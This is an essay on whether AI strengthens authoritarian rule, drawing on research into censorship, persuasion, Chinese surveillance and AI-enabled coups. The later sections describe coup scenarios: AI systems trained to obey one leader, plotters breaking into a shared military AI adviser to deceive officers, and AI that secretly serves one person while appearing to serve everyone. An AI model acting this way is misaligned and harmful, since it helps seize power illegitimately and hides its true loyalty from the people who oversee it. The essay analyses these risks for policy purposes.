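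AI systems learn from records of what people say and do, so fear of repression can spoil their training data. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang calls this an "authoritarian data problem", in which more repression leaves less useful information in the data. He tested this in an experiment with data on Chinese censorship. According to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), AI censored less accurately where there had been more censorship and repression. Its accuracy fell further in times of crisis, when people reveal their true preferences and a government most needs the software to work.

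Yang found that more data did not easily solve the problem, but that information from the free world helped. Yang and Roberts (2023) argue in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that data from democracies are valuable for AI that autocracies use in repression, and that censorship and propaganda from autocracies can influence AI built in democracies. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, agrees that foreign posts could improve censorship software but sees limits to this, and notes that users keep inventing puns, euphemisms and cultural references to evade the software. The shortage of examples may matter less for a large language model, which has already learned from a lot of foreign dissent, than for software trained only on what local people dare to write.

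Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue more broadly in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI can weaken autocracies by reinforcing their rulers' ideologies and fantasies. Critics and voters in a democracy may notice when an algorithm keeps making the same mistake, but fewer people in an autocracy can safely point it out, so the error can reinforce itself. In a follow-up on Crooked Timber, *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023), one of the three describes their boldly stated arguments as "plausibility claims" and cites Yang's work as actual evidence. However, Yang's experiment concerns censorship and does not show that rulers with AI make worse decisions overall.

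Officials have their own reasons to mislead the ruler. *Juking the Stats*, an article on information problems in China, describes how leaders use economic statistics to monitor local officials cheaply, which gives those officials a reason to manipulate the figures. AI could help leaders detect this by comparing the reported figures with satellite pictures, electricity use or payments, which are harder to fake.

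AI might also listen to people in private to learn what they won't say in public. If people flatter the leader in public and curse him at dinner, a microphone in the dining room would reveal a lot, but only while they thought the room was safe. Secret listening gives a ruler honest information but doesn't frighten anyone. Once people know about it, they become frightened and talk at dinner as they do in public. A ruler who wants both honest information and fear has to keep people unsure who is listening, or rely on behaviour they can't easily disguise, such as where they go and whom they meet.

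Even full knowledge of what everyone thinks might not be enough to predict an uprising. Kuran's explanation depends on how many other protesters each person needs to see before joining. Suppose that in a square of ten people, one will protest alone, another will join once there is one protester, another once there are two, and so on up to nine. All ten end up protesting. If the person who needed to see one protester now needs to see two, nobody joins the first protester, who is arrested, even though opinion in the square has hardly changed. To predict the outcome, a ruler would have to know each person's threshold as well as their opinions, and many people don't know their own threshold until the moment comes.

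A ruler can be poorly informed even when the police are well informed. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine* sets out a model in which repression and bad decisions reinforce each other, and better-informed subordinates can't stop a leader's mistake. AI might give those subordinates excellent information and still leave them unable to stop it.

### Can AI tell when people are lying?

A reliable lie detector would make much of this concealment useless. Officials could ask everyone once a year whether they were loyal and act on the answers. Current systems are nowhere near good enough for that.

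*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 25 years of attempts to detect lies from words alone. The researchers pooled 3,653 models from 97 datasets and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Careful manual methods reach about 70%. Large language models did slightly worse than simple statistical models, and testing a system on a different dataset lowered predicted accuracy by 4.7 percentage points. In some studies, performance fell to chance when researchers moved a system to a new kind of lie, for example from false opinions to false intentions.

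Even these figures may overstate the technology's accuracy, because only about one report in eight used statements that researchers could verify as true or false. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect of unreliable labels. It tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on three kinds of transcript. The model was correct about 80% of the time on courtroom testimony and 75% on hotel reviews, but only 56% when people described someone they liked or disliked, lying or telling the truth as instructed. The courtroom labels came from trial outcomes, so the model may partly have been predicting verdicts. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) tested several language models, with and without guidance from psychological theories, and reports an overall accuracy of 54.6%, about the same as unaided people.

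If the 100 million adults in the earlier example were tested with a lie detector that was 74.4% accurate on both liars and honest people, it would catch 7,440 of the 10,000 organisers and wrongly flag 25.6 million other people as liars.

This is not very reassuring. Better systems may be possible, since Loconte and colleagues blame the ceiling largely on poor data and research habits. Their comparison also includes only 12 reports on large language models, which researchers mostly used without training them for the task. More importantly, a state can check a statement against other evidence instead of judging its wording. If a man says he spent the evening at home, the police can check his phone's location. This is ordinary surveillance with a faster search, and it catches lies about actions much better than lies about beliefs. Even a fake lie detector can be useful, as interrogators have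 long used the polygraph to get confessions from people who believe in it.

### AI as a propagandist

The evidence that AI can persuade people is much better. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the three on political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes with a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. The researchers measured the effect by comparing participants with a control group who had chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

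| Persuader | Number | Gain in agreement over the control group, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI models | 6 | about 13 |

The human experts had good reason to try hard. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves, were paid for hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them. In the fourth experiment, AI raised far more money for Save the Children than professional canvassers did, though participants were donating part of a £1 bonus.

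AI seems to have been more persuasive than the debaters because it wrote more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart, which would help a propagandist.

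However, when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the shift AI had produced had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect or any effect on donations.

One 14-minute conversation can't show what years of exposure would do. Repetition might sustain or strengthen the effect, or it might make people bored and cynical. The participants were paid volunteers who could read whatever they liked afterwards. A totalitarian government could block other sources, make the conversations compulsory and start with children. But its subjects would know who was talking to them and why, and changing someone's mind about a policy may be easier than making them love a ruler who has imprisoned a relative.

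The economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found that Germans who grew up under the Nazis were still markedly more antisemitic than older and younger Germans in surveys half a century later. The Nazis used schools, youth groups and radio, so years of one-sided teaching can leave a lasting mark without AI. How much a patient personal AI tutor would add is unknown. It may not matter much to some rulers, since propaganda can work without convincing anyone. The political scientist Haifeng Huang argues that crude propaganda demonstrates a government's strength, because only a powerful state can make everyone sit through it. An AI system's skill at arguing would add little to propaganda used for that purpose.

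### The same tools for dissidents

Opponents of a regime can use much of this technology too. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap persuasion could help grassroots activists compete with richer rivals. The political scientist Rory Truex, in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships*, discusses both the fear of permanent repression and the hope that chatbots will empower citizens because they are hard to censor. A dissident could use a model to search leaked files for evidence of corruption, or to invent new code words faster than censors learn the old ones. In 2020 the Belarusian artist Andrew Maximov released a video of software that he said could identify masked riot police.

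Dissidents could also attack the surveillance system by creating false positives. If an app made a million loyal citizens' phones send suspicious-looking messages, the police in the earlier example would have to investigate roughly twice as many people to find the same number of organisers.

These uses probably would not balance the state's, because the state controls the telephone networks and can punish people for having the wrong software. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can also report users to the state, so dissidents are better off with a model that runs on their own computer, unless the police seize the computer. Their main advantage is that they only need to find a few people they can trust, while the state has to read everyone's messages. Police chatbots posing as friends would make trustworthy people harder to find.

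## What existing surveillance systems show

Several governments already use AI to watch their populations, so parts of the argument can be compared with practice. Most of the detailed evidence comes from China and mainly concerns cameras, phones and databases that police were using before large language models became common.

### The policing platform in Xinjiang

Since late 2016, the Chinese government has subjected some 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in the north-western region of Xinjiang to mass detention, political indoctrination and limits on movement. One of its main tools is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which combines data on residents and flags people for officials to investigate. Much of what outsiders know about the platform comes from a phone app that officials use to communicate with it. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app in early 2018,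 had Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineer it, and described the results in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019).

The platform draws on street cameras, checkpoints, devices that pick up the identifying addresses of nearby phones, and records of parcels, petrol and electricity. Equipment at some checkpoints reads people's phones without their knowledge as they walk through. Officials add other details by hand during home visits, including a person's height, blood type, and religious and political status. They also note whether the person belongs to any of 36 suspect types or uses any of 51 suspect network tools, including WhatsApp.

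The platform then sends officials on what the app calls "investigative missions". Many of the triggers are mundane:

| What the platform flags | What the official has to find out |
|---|---|
| A household uses an unusual amount of electricity | Whether there is an innocent reason, such as new appliances, renovation or farming |
| A phone, identity card or vehicle drops out of the system | Why it disappeared (for a card, the options include hospital, travel and "political education") |
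| Someone other than the registered owner buys petrol for a car | Why the driver and the owner are different people |
| Someone has stayed abroad "too long" | Where they went, why, and whom they know there |
| Someone's relative has a new phone number | Why the relative got it |

After the visit, the official records whether the person seems suspicious and the police should investigate further. When the platform recognises a wanted person at a checkpoint, the app can instruct officers to collect information, hold the person for questioning or make an immediate arrest. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim could move freely for a week after the police released him from detention. Then an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall, and officers advised him to avoid public places. After another alarm at a checkpoint, he spent weeks at home. Residence rules under Mao kept nearly everyone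 in place, whereas the platform lets officials confine selected people while others travel where employers need them.

Much of the platform seems to run on simple if-then rules, such as "if the driver is not the registered owner, investigate the driver". Human Rights Watch could not tell whether the central system also does more advanced analysis, because it examined only a November 2017 version of the app and never logged in. The platform apparently could not detect when a missing person had merely left Xinjiang, since officials had to enter that themselves.

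The system also requires many people. Since 2014 the authorities have sent 200,000 officials and employees of state bodies to visit and watch residents. That is one for every 65 Turkic Muslims in the region, though they may not all have served at the same time. The same ratio across China would require more than 21 million people. One official complained that colleagues' eyes were red from keeping up with the work the platform required. Supervisors also use the app to score these officials, and those who perform poorly risk coming under suspicion themselves.

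Leaked government documents give some idea of the consequences. In November 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published a bulletin reporting that the platform had flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", meaning the camps, and put 706 in criminal detention, together about two-thirds of those flagged. In 2020 Human Rights Watch analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. The listed reasons for detention included studying the Quran without permission and travelling without permission.

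Xinjiang is a test of whether AI can find opponents who aren't already on a list. The surveillance platform there did flag new people, but there is little sign that it could tell opponents from anyone else. Officials defined suspicion so broadly that it covered ordinary behaviour, then detained most of the people flagged. A government willing to detain people who don't oppose it can terrorise a region this way. Many former residents told Human Rights Watch that they avoided saying anything of substance to their families or neighbours.

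### Does facial recognition reduce protest?

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tried to find out whether facial recognition reduces protest in China. They took 9,267 instances of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a database that software compiles from news reports. They matched these with government purchasing records, including about 28,000 contracts between public security agencies and facial-recognition firms. They then compared prefectures, the administrative areas below provinces, quarter by quarter.

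Police bought more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.20 standard deviations the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, police departments hired fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol.

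It is harder to find out whether the purchases worked. Police buy the technology in troubled places, so a simple comparison could make it look as if facial recognition caused unrest. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get round this. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain affect whether people in a particular prefecture protest too, and the police don't control the weather. The researchers had a statistical procedure select the combinations of 18 weather measures that best predicted unrest. They then checked whether weather that favoured unrest led to less of it where the police already had more AI. In simplified form, their model is:

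unrest = *a* × AI + *b* × weather + *c* × (AI × weather)

"AI" is the total number of facial-recognition contracts that local police had signed by the previous quarter, and "weather" is the amount of unrest predicted from the weather. Both, along with unrest itself, are measured in standard deviations from the average. The full model also accounts for lasting differences between prefectures and for nationwide changes.

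The researchers estimated *b* at 0.918 and *c* at −0.227. In a prefecture with an average stock of AI, an increase of one standard deviation in protest weather raised unrest by 0.918 standard deviations. Where the stock of AI was one standard deviation above average, the same increase raised unrest by 0.691 standard deviations, a quarter less. A similarly large combined stock of AI and cameras cut the effect by more than half.

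AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies made no clear difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect efficient local governments that like new technology. Prefectures with more past unrest also didn't respond differently to the weather.

The effect on the overall amount of unrest is much smaller than "a quarter" suggests. The estimate of *a* is only −0.008. At average levels of protest weather, one standard deviation more AI went with about 0.15 fewer unrest events per quarter, against an average of 2.4. Facial recognition seems to have reduced surges in unrest more than it lowered the usual level. The estimate of *c* is also uncertain. It is statistically significant only at the 10% level in the basic model, though it is firmer when the researchers allow for population.

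Although the weather was close to random, the amount of AI each police force had was not, so a force that bought a lot of facial recognition may also have recruited more informers or put more pressure on organisers' families. Beraja and colleagues found that neither police hiring nor local leaders' career incentives explained their result, but they had no count of informers. Their contract data show what the police bought but not how they used it, and their measure of unrest includes demands and threats as well as protests.

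The researchers also found that repression helped the AI industry. Firms that won a police contract after local unrest released about ten more software products within two years, a rise of 49%, some of them for commercial customers. The firms also became about three times as likely to start exporting. A government can therefore fund better surveillance technology partly by creating a market for it. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main source of China's political stability.

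### The people behind the cameras

In *The Sentinel State* (2023), the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that Chinese surveillance depends above all on labour. He relied largely on local yearbooks, in which officials in China's nearly 3,000 counties report their achievements and sometimes disclose how many people they watch.

China has relatively few secret police. In an interview with Kuo (2024), *The Sentinel State*, Pei said that the main domestic security agency probably has about 100,000 agents. China would have 8.4 million agents if it had as many per inhabitant as the Stasi did. The Communist Party instead spreads the work across universities, state companies, neighbourhood committees and informants, and a special party committee at each level of government coordinates them.

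In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), Pei estimates that the most common type of informant makes up 0.7–1.1% of China's population, or 9.8 to 15.4 million people, most of them unpaid. The Boston radio station WBUR (2024) gives a slightly higher figure of 16 million. Informers made up about 1.15% of East Germany's population, so the gap between the two countries is much smaller for informants than for officers. But the two countries' informants did somewhat different work. Pei told Cheung (2024), in *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State*, that only about 3% of what Chinese informants report concerns dissidents, banned religious groups and similar targets, while the rest is about what is going on in society generally.

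Pei thinks technology makes China's system more effective than the Stasi, because police in Shanghai can know that someone has arrived from Beijing as soon as he turns on his phone. But people can use a mask to defeat a camera and aluminium foil to stop the police tracking their phone, while they can't be sure which of their colleagues are informants. Local officials and informants still have to check where people on watch lists are. Before politically sensitive dates, the authorities may assign five people to watch one important target.

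Pei estimates that the two main watch lists cover 7.3 to 12.7 million people, slightly under 1% of the population. Assigning five watchers to each person would take 36 to 64 million watchers, so the authorities can watch only a few people that closely. Pei thinks an economic slump could overwhelm the system if it turned another 1% of the population into potential threats. A slump would also make the system harder to fund, since local governments cover about 85% of domestic security spending and cameras need constant cleaning and upgrades.

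His most important point for claims about AI is that the system can watch known threats but cannot foresee unknown ones. The protests against Covid lockdowns in late 2022 surprised the central government. They came on a Saturday, when many officials were off duty, and the authorities in Shanghai lost time waiting for instructions from Beijing. That December, The New York Times reported that police had afterwards used phone data and facial recognition to track down participants.

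Pei may underestimate surveillance technology because of the sources he relies on. County officials write about their informants and watch lists, but the technical details are secret, and he acknowledges that outsiders know little about how the technology works. The fall in police hiring that Beraja and colleagues found suggests that AI does replace some salaried officers. Language models could also take over sorting the reports from ten million informants, but it is less clear how they could replace the informants, who hear things because people trust them.

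### Social credit

China's social credit system is a loose set of schemes that the central government set out to build in a 2014 plan, and much of it concerns whether companies pay their taxes and obey regulations. There is no national score for each citizen, although popular accounts describe a single score that rises and falls with everything a person does. Sania and colleagues mention the system in passing as an example of AI surveillance that scores behaviour.

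China's social credit system affects individuals most forcefully through a court blacklist of people who have not complied with a judgment, typically by failing to pay a debt. People on the list cannot buy plane or high-speed train tickets. According to China's national credit information centre, the restrictions had blocked 17.5 million plane ticket purchases by the end of 2018. The blacklist can also affect critics of the government. In 2017, the investigative journalist Liu Hu found that he could not book a flight because he had been blacklisted after losing a defamation case.

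Some local governments in China experimented with scoring residents. Rongcheng, a city on the east coast, started residents on 1,000 points and added or deducted points for things like volunteering and traffic offences. The pilots varied from place to place, and in 2020 the central government told local officials not to impose penalties without a legal basis. Many foreign reports also confused the state's plans with Sesame Credit, a voluntary score that a private company offers its customers.

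Pei told Cheung that he expected social credit to be less successful than "grid management", because social credit is technically much harder. Under grid management, an attendant with a smartphone patrols an area of about 1,000 people and reports problems. Covering all of China this way takes about 1.4 million attendants, and Pei says paying them and combining their reports are also difficult.

Most of social credit is ordinary record-keeping, so it is weak evidence of the power of AI. It is better evidence of how easily a state can punish people once ticket offices have to check a list. If every airline refuses to carry a person, the state can restrict their travel without arresting them.

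### Similar tools in democracies

Sania and colleagues followed each of their six systems through ten stages, from the original idea and purchase to testing, oversight and current use. They looked for features that support six traits of authoritarian practice:

- coercive capacity, or executive control over force and other forms of compulsion
- the erosion of accountability
- symbolic safeguards, which exist on paper but restrain nobody
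- control of information, including invasive monitoring
- anticipatory repression, or action against people before they do anything
- boundary control, or the exclusion of particular groups, especially minorities

| System and place | Purpose | One problem the researchers describe |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety, United States | Reading car number plates | Police gave vague reasons for their searches, which made audits ineffective |
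| Live facial recognition vans, Britain | Finding suspects in public | Operators had wide discretion and little regulation |
| SlimmeCheck, Amsterdam | Detecting welfare fraud | It wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch citizenship more often |
| Lavender, Israel (used in Gaza) | Identifying military targets | Analysts reportedly spent about 20 seconds checking each target |
| IJOP, Xinjiang | Policing | Cameras feeding the platform used software to detect Uyghurs |
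| Sfera, Moscow | Facial recognition in the metro | Police used it to detain people for taking part in protests |

The Israeli army disputes the account of Lavender and says that analysts verify that targets meet legal criteria and internal rules. Moscow is the clearest example of officials introducing a system for one purpose and then using it against political opponents. The city presented Sfera as a way to modernise fare payment, but by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 residents over protests. People who had protested before also reported that police arrested them ahead of major holidays, before any protest had begun.

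The researchers found features that can enable authoritarianism in every country they studied, but the features varied. Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, reports that control of information and anticipatory repression appeared in the Chinese and Russian systems, while symbolic safeguards were more of a concern in the American and Israeli ones. Officials are known to have formally dismantled only one of the six systems, Amsterdam's SlimmeCheck. The city tested it, published the results and abandoned it after audits found bias.

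Sania and colleagues deliberately did not study features that restrain abuse, leaving them for later research. Anyone who looks only for features that could help an authoritarian will probably find some in almost any police database, so the comparison can't show that these systems are equally dangerous in a democracy and a dictatorship. The researchers also found less information about oversight and safeguards in the Chinese, Russian and Israeli cases. Their examples still show that linked databases and weak audits can help an authoritarian even when the AI is not especially advanced.

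### Language models

There is less evidence about large language models, and much of it comes from leaks or from companies that noticed how customers were using their products. In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch described a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples for training a language model to flag politically sensitive posts. The examples included complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty as well as obvious dissent. Such software could recognise criticism that contains no banned word, but the leak did not show who built the system or how accurate it was.

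OpenAI reported in February 2025 that it had banned accounts, probably based in China, whose users had used ChatGPT to help debug code for a tool to monitor social media. The users claimed that the tool sent Chinese authorities reports on protests abroad. In October 2025 the company described another user who wanted help with a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records to warn of travel by Uyghurs. OpenAI could see what these people asked for, but not whether any police force used the result.

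AI surveillance extends beyond China. In March 2025 the Guardian and the Israeli magazine +972 reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was building a language model trained on intercepted Palestinian conversations. Intelligence officers could ask such a model about particular people instead of searching the recordings themselves. The journalists could not establish whether the army had started using it.

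Language models have not made human staff unnecessary in the cases known so far. In February 2026 OpenAI described a user connected with Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to edit reports on a campaign to harass the Chinese government's critics abroad. The campaign appeared to involve hundreds of operators and thousands of fake accounts.

The best-documented gain from AI surveillance is stronger policing of people the authorities have already targeted, whether individual protesters in Moscow or a whole ethnic group in Xinjiang. No published evidence shows a government reliably finding unknown opponents across an entire country or controlling what everyone believes. Xinjiang comes closest to total control, but the authorities there also relied on camps, checkpoints and home visits by officials.

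## Could a ruler do without soldiers, officials and workers?

Every ruler so far has needed officials, like those in Xinjiang, to carry out his orders, soldiers to defend him, and workers to pay for both. Some researchers regard the chance that these people will refuse as the last check on a ruler whom the courts, the press and voters can no longer restrain. AI that could do the jobs of officials, soldiers and workers would remove that check. The argument depends on how much refusal has limited rulers, whether machines can take over enough of the work, and whether they would obey orders that people won't.

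### When people refuse orders

In late February 1917, soldiers of the Volynsky regiment fired on demonstrators in Petrograd, then the Russian capital, and killed dozens. The next morning they shot their commander and went to persuade other regiments to join them. By evening much of the garrison had mutinied, and the tsar abdicated within days.

In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the student protesters in Beijing. A court martial sentenced him to five years in prison. Other officers led his army into the city with units from across the country, and on the night of 3 June soldiers shot their way through the crowds towards Tiananmen Square, killing at least hundreds of people. Unlike the tsar, who couldn't find another garrison, the Chinese government was able to find other generals.

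Civilians can refuse too. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed a nationalist politician, Wolfgang Kapp, as chancellor. Most of the regular army would not fight them. But the central bank would not give Kapp money, many civil servants ignored his orders, and a general strike shut down the city. He gave up after four days.

Whether refusal spreads depends on what people expect others to do. Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power* (2014), applied this idea to military coups, using 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. Singh thinks a coup is a coordination game, in which each officer wants to do whatever the other officers are doing. People tend to think of it instead as a battle that the stronger side wins, or a sort of election that the more popular side wins. *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, a review on the political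 science website Good Authority, explains that plotters seize the main radio station to convince everyone in the army that nearly everyone else in the army already supports them.

Suppose that an officer prefers the government, and that acting on this preference is worth 2 points to him. Ending up on the losing side, whichever it is, costs him 10. If *p* is the chance that the coup succeeds, then on average:

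- backing the government is worth 2 − 10*p*
- backing the coup is worth −10(1 − *p*)

In this example, the officer will help overthrow a government he likes once he thinks the coup has a better than 60% chance of succeeding, and that chance depends on what the other officers expect him to do.

In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Tom Davidson of Forethought describes another tactic from Singh's book. The plotters call the senior commanders together and announce that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and nobody objects.

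Critics think Singh overstates the role of expectations. In a review of *Seizing Power*, Mitchell Sutton (2016) points out that the theory assumes officers care more about avoiding a fight within the army than about their own interests and beliefs. He adds that the statistical evidence relies on only two patterns, one of which is that senior officers succeed more often. Senior officers are more believable, but they also command more troops, which could also explain their success. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* cites a coup in Singh's own account that collapsed when mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters.

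This disagreement affects how much would be lost if machines replaced soldiers. If Singh is right, soldiers will often serve a ruler they dislike because they expect everyone else to, so the possibility that they will refuse is a weaker check than it looks. If loyalty matters more, as his critics suggest, replacing loyal soldiers with machines would remove a valuable check.

### Who has to be paid

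A ruler also has to keep paying the people who don't refuse. In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three other political scientists worked out the consequences in their selectorate theory. They distinguish the winning coalition, the supporters a ruler can't do without, from the selectorate, the larger group from which he could draw replacements.

In a simplified version that ignores public services and future payoffs, the state has revenue *R*, the coalition has *W* members and the selectorate has *S*. A challenger could promise to share all the revenue among his own coalition, giving each member *R*/*W*. But a supporter who defects to him has only a *W*/*S* chance of ending up in that coalition, so on average the offer is worth *R*/*W* × *W*/*S*, or *R*/*S*. The ruler can keep all his supporters by paying each of them slightly more than that, which costs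 him about *W* × *R*/*S* in total, or a fraction *W*/*S* of the revenue.

| Invented case | Supporters needed (*W*) | People who could do the job (*S*) | Share of revenue they can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human soldiers and officials | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10% |
| AI, with helpers who are easy to replace | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| AI that few people understand | 1,000 | 1,250 | 80% |

The percentages are only a rough guide, but they suggest that a ruler who replaced his army with machines might then depend on a few engineers for his power, unless he could replace them too.

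### AI-enabled coups

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider what would happen if a ruler could do without soldiers, officials and workers. They imagine AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, cyber attack and similar work. They acknowledge that this goes far beyond the AI of 2025 but think it could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

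To show how large an AI workforce might be, they estimate how many copies the largest AI company could run at once in 2030:

| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| The company's computing power, in calculations per second | 10²³ (about 100 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, at 40% of full speed) |
| Computing power of one human brain | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Copies running at once | 1 million to 10 billion |
| Equivalent in human workers, if AI works 8,760 hours a year and people work 1,800 | about 5 million to 50 billion |

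For comparison, Davidson and colleagues put the number of people doing research and development worldwide at about 20 million. The range is so wide because nobody knows how much computing the brain does. They favour the upper end because they expect AI to become more efficient once it helps with AI research. The estimate assumes that AI gets as much useful work out of each calculation as a brain does, and that the company uses all its chips to run these AI workers. Even the lowest figure is larger than the civilian workforce of the US federal government, but the AI workers could do physical work only if someone built robots for them.

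Such a workforce would matter most if it were singularly loyal to one person or small group. At present an American president who wanted a coup would get little help from his soldiers. Davidson told AXRP that they are loyal to the Constitution, strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to feel the same. He added that current law might allow a government to program military robots simply to follow the head of state. Davidson and colleagues sketch three ways in which AI could end up with the wrong loyalties:

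- **In an AI company**, managers replace senior engineers with AI that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits as well, but the managers argue successfully that these would hurt productivity.
- **In the armed forces**, a tense rivalry with another country leads officials to buy robot soldiers in a hurry. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first.
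- **In government**, a popular president orders AI systems throughout the executive branch that put his directives first and check only minimally whether they are legal. Officials resign and the press protests, but the courts let him go ahead.

These stories are more believable because nobody in them has to be planning a coup when the systems are installed. The ruler's need for other people's cooperation also remains a check for a while, since the engineers, officers and judges could all have refused. Refusing to approve a purchase is much safer than refusing an order to shoot, but people are also easier to talk out of it, because buying software doesn't look like a coup.

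Davidson and colleagues also worry about exclusive access, where a few people have much better AI than everyone else. A head of state might use it to win elections, find gaps in the constitution, and prosecute opponents under laws that officials never had time to enforce. One scenario applies AI to Singh's coordination game. Most of the armed forces rely on the same AI adviser, and plotters break into it and use it to tell every officer at once that the rest of the army supports the coup. They add that someone could build AI that secretly serves one person while appearing to serve everybody.

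Davidson told AXRP that a plotter might need only 10% of military AI systems to be loyal to him, if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. A seemingly cautious rule, such as having robots stand still whenever the legal position is unclear, is therefore rather dangerous.

Capozza argues in *When Coups Win* that plotters strike as soon as their chance of success justifies the risk of execution. In his model, this is why about half of coups succeed, whatever kind of government they attack. If that is right, AI that made coups easier would lead mainly to more attempts rather than a higher success rate, which is a reason to watch the number of attempts more closely.

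### Robots, repairs and rival companies

Robots lag well behind software. Davidson and colleagues accept that building robots that match people at every task would take significant progress, though they cite a rough estimate that the cost of running a humanoid robot could fall from $18 an hour to below $1. Armies have moved faster with simpler machines. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade said it had attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv with drones and ground robots instead of infantry, but people controlled the machines remotely. A drone can kill a protester much more easily than it can search a flat or take a prisoner to a cell.

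The delay in automating physical work may be a bigger obstacle to governing without people than to seizing power. Davidson and colleagues note that a few battalions have been enough for past coups, provided the rest of the army stayed out. Kapp had enough soldiers to take Berlin but could not govern once he held it. Software might soon do the work of the bank officials and civil servants who ignored him, but it could not have run the trams or the power stations, so the workers striking there would probably still have beaten him.

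Machines also need people to repair them, supply them with electricity and replace their chips. Selectorate theory suggests that these people would be powerful if they were few and hard to replace. A country that imports its most advanced chips, as nearly all do, would also depend on foreigners. Davidson and colleagues assume that AI will eventually do the maintenance and manufacturing too. In that case, a ruler would have to keep these workers on his side only until robots could repair one another.

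Competition between AI developers should reduce the danger. If several companies have AI of similar quality, a government can buy military systems from more than one of them and use each company's AI to check the others'. Davidson and colleagues recommend this. They think the danger is much greater if only one developer is at the frontier, but they don't think competition removes it. A company that automated its AI research might pull far ahead of its rivals, and several companies could all supply systems that obey the same president.

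### AI that refuses

Developers can also train AI to refuse, as some soldiers do. In *Claude's Constitution*, which the AI company Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values and behaviour the company wants from them. They accept the argument that illegitimate seizures of power have needed many people's cooperation, so they want Claude to act as one of those people and refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic. In a passage that appears in the law review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, they compare Claude to a soldier who "might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters".

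The document also contains a few absolute prohibitions. According to a commentary from the University of Oxford (2026), one forbids helping anyone try to seize "unprecedented and illegitimate degrees of absolute societal, military, or economic control". An ordinary coup in a small country might not count as unprecedented, in which case it would fall under the general instruction to refuse, which leaves more to the model's judgment. By late 2025, OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, listed purposes for which nobody should ever use the company's models, including persecution and mass surveillance.

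The strength of these rules depends on the companies behind them. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes Claude's constitution as a training tool that neither binds Anthropic nor creates legal liability. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, objects to the word "constitution" because a real one limits the ruler's power to protect the ruled. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that the American Constitution gets some of its strength from being hard to amend, but he thinks it is far too early for Anthropic to make Claude's hard to change. Claude's constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-access models. A government could ask for a specialised model, or download one that its developer has made public and retrain it to obey.

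Refusal is difficult to get right even when everyone involved means well. Davidson and colleagues want AI to follow the law, but point out that it may lack the context to recognise an illegal order, and that people could give it false information about recent events. In a constitutional crisis, the authorities may disagree about what the law is. The researchers consider three ways to settle such cases and find a problem with each. If AI follows the intentions of the people who wrote its rules, those people gain enormous power. If it defers to a committee, the committee could stage a coup. If it relies on its own reading of the text, someone may find a loophole.

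They therefore recommend limits on people as well as on AI. No single official should be able to command enough military AI for a coup, so orders would pass through several officers or need several people's approval. More tentatively, they suggest banning fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, so human troops would have to handle any uprising.

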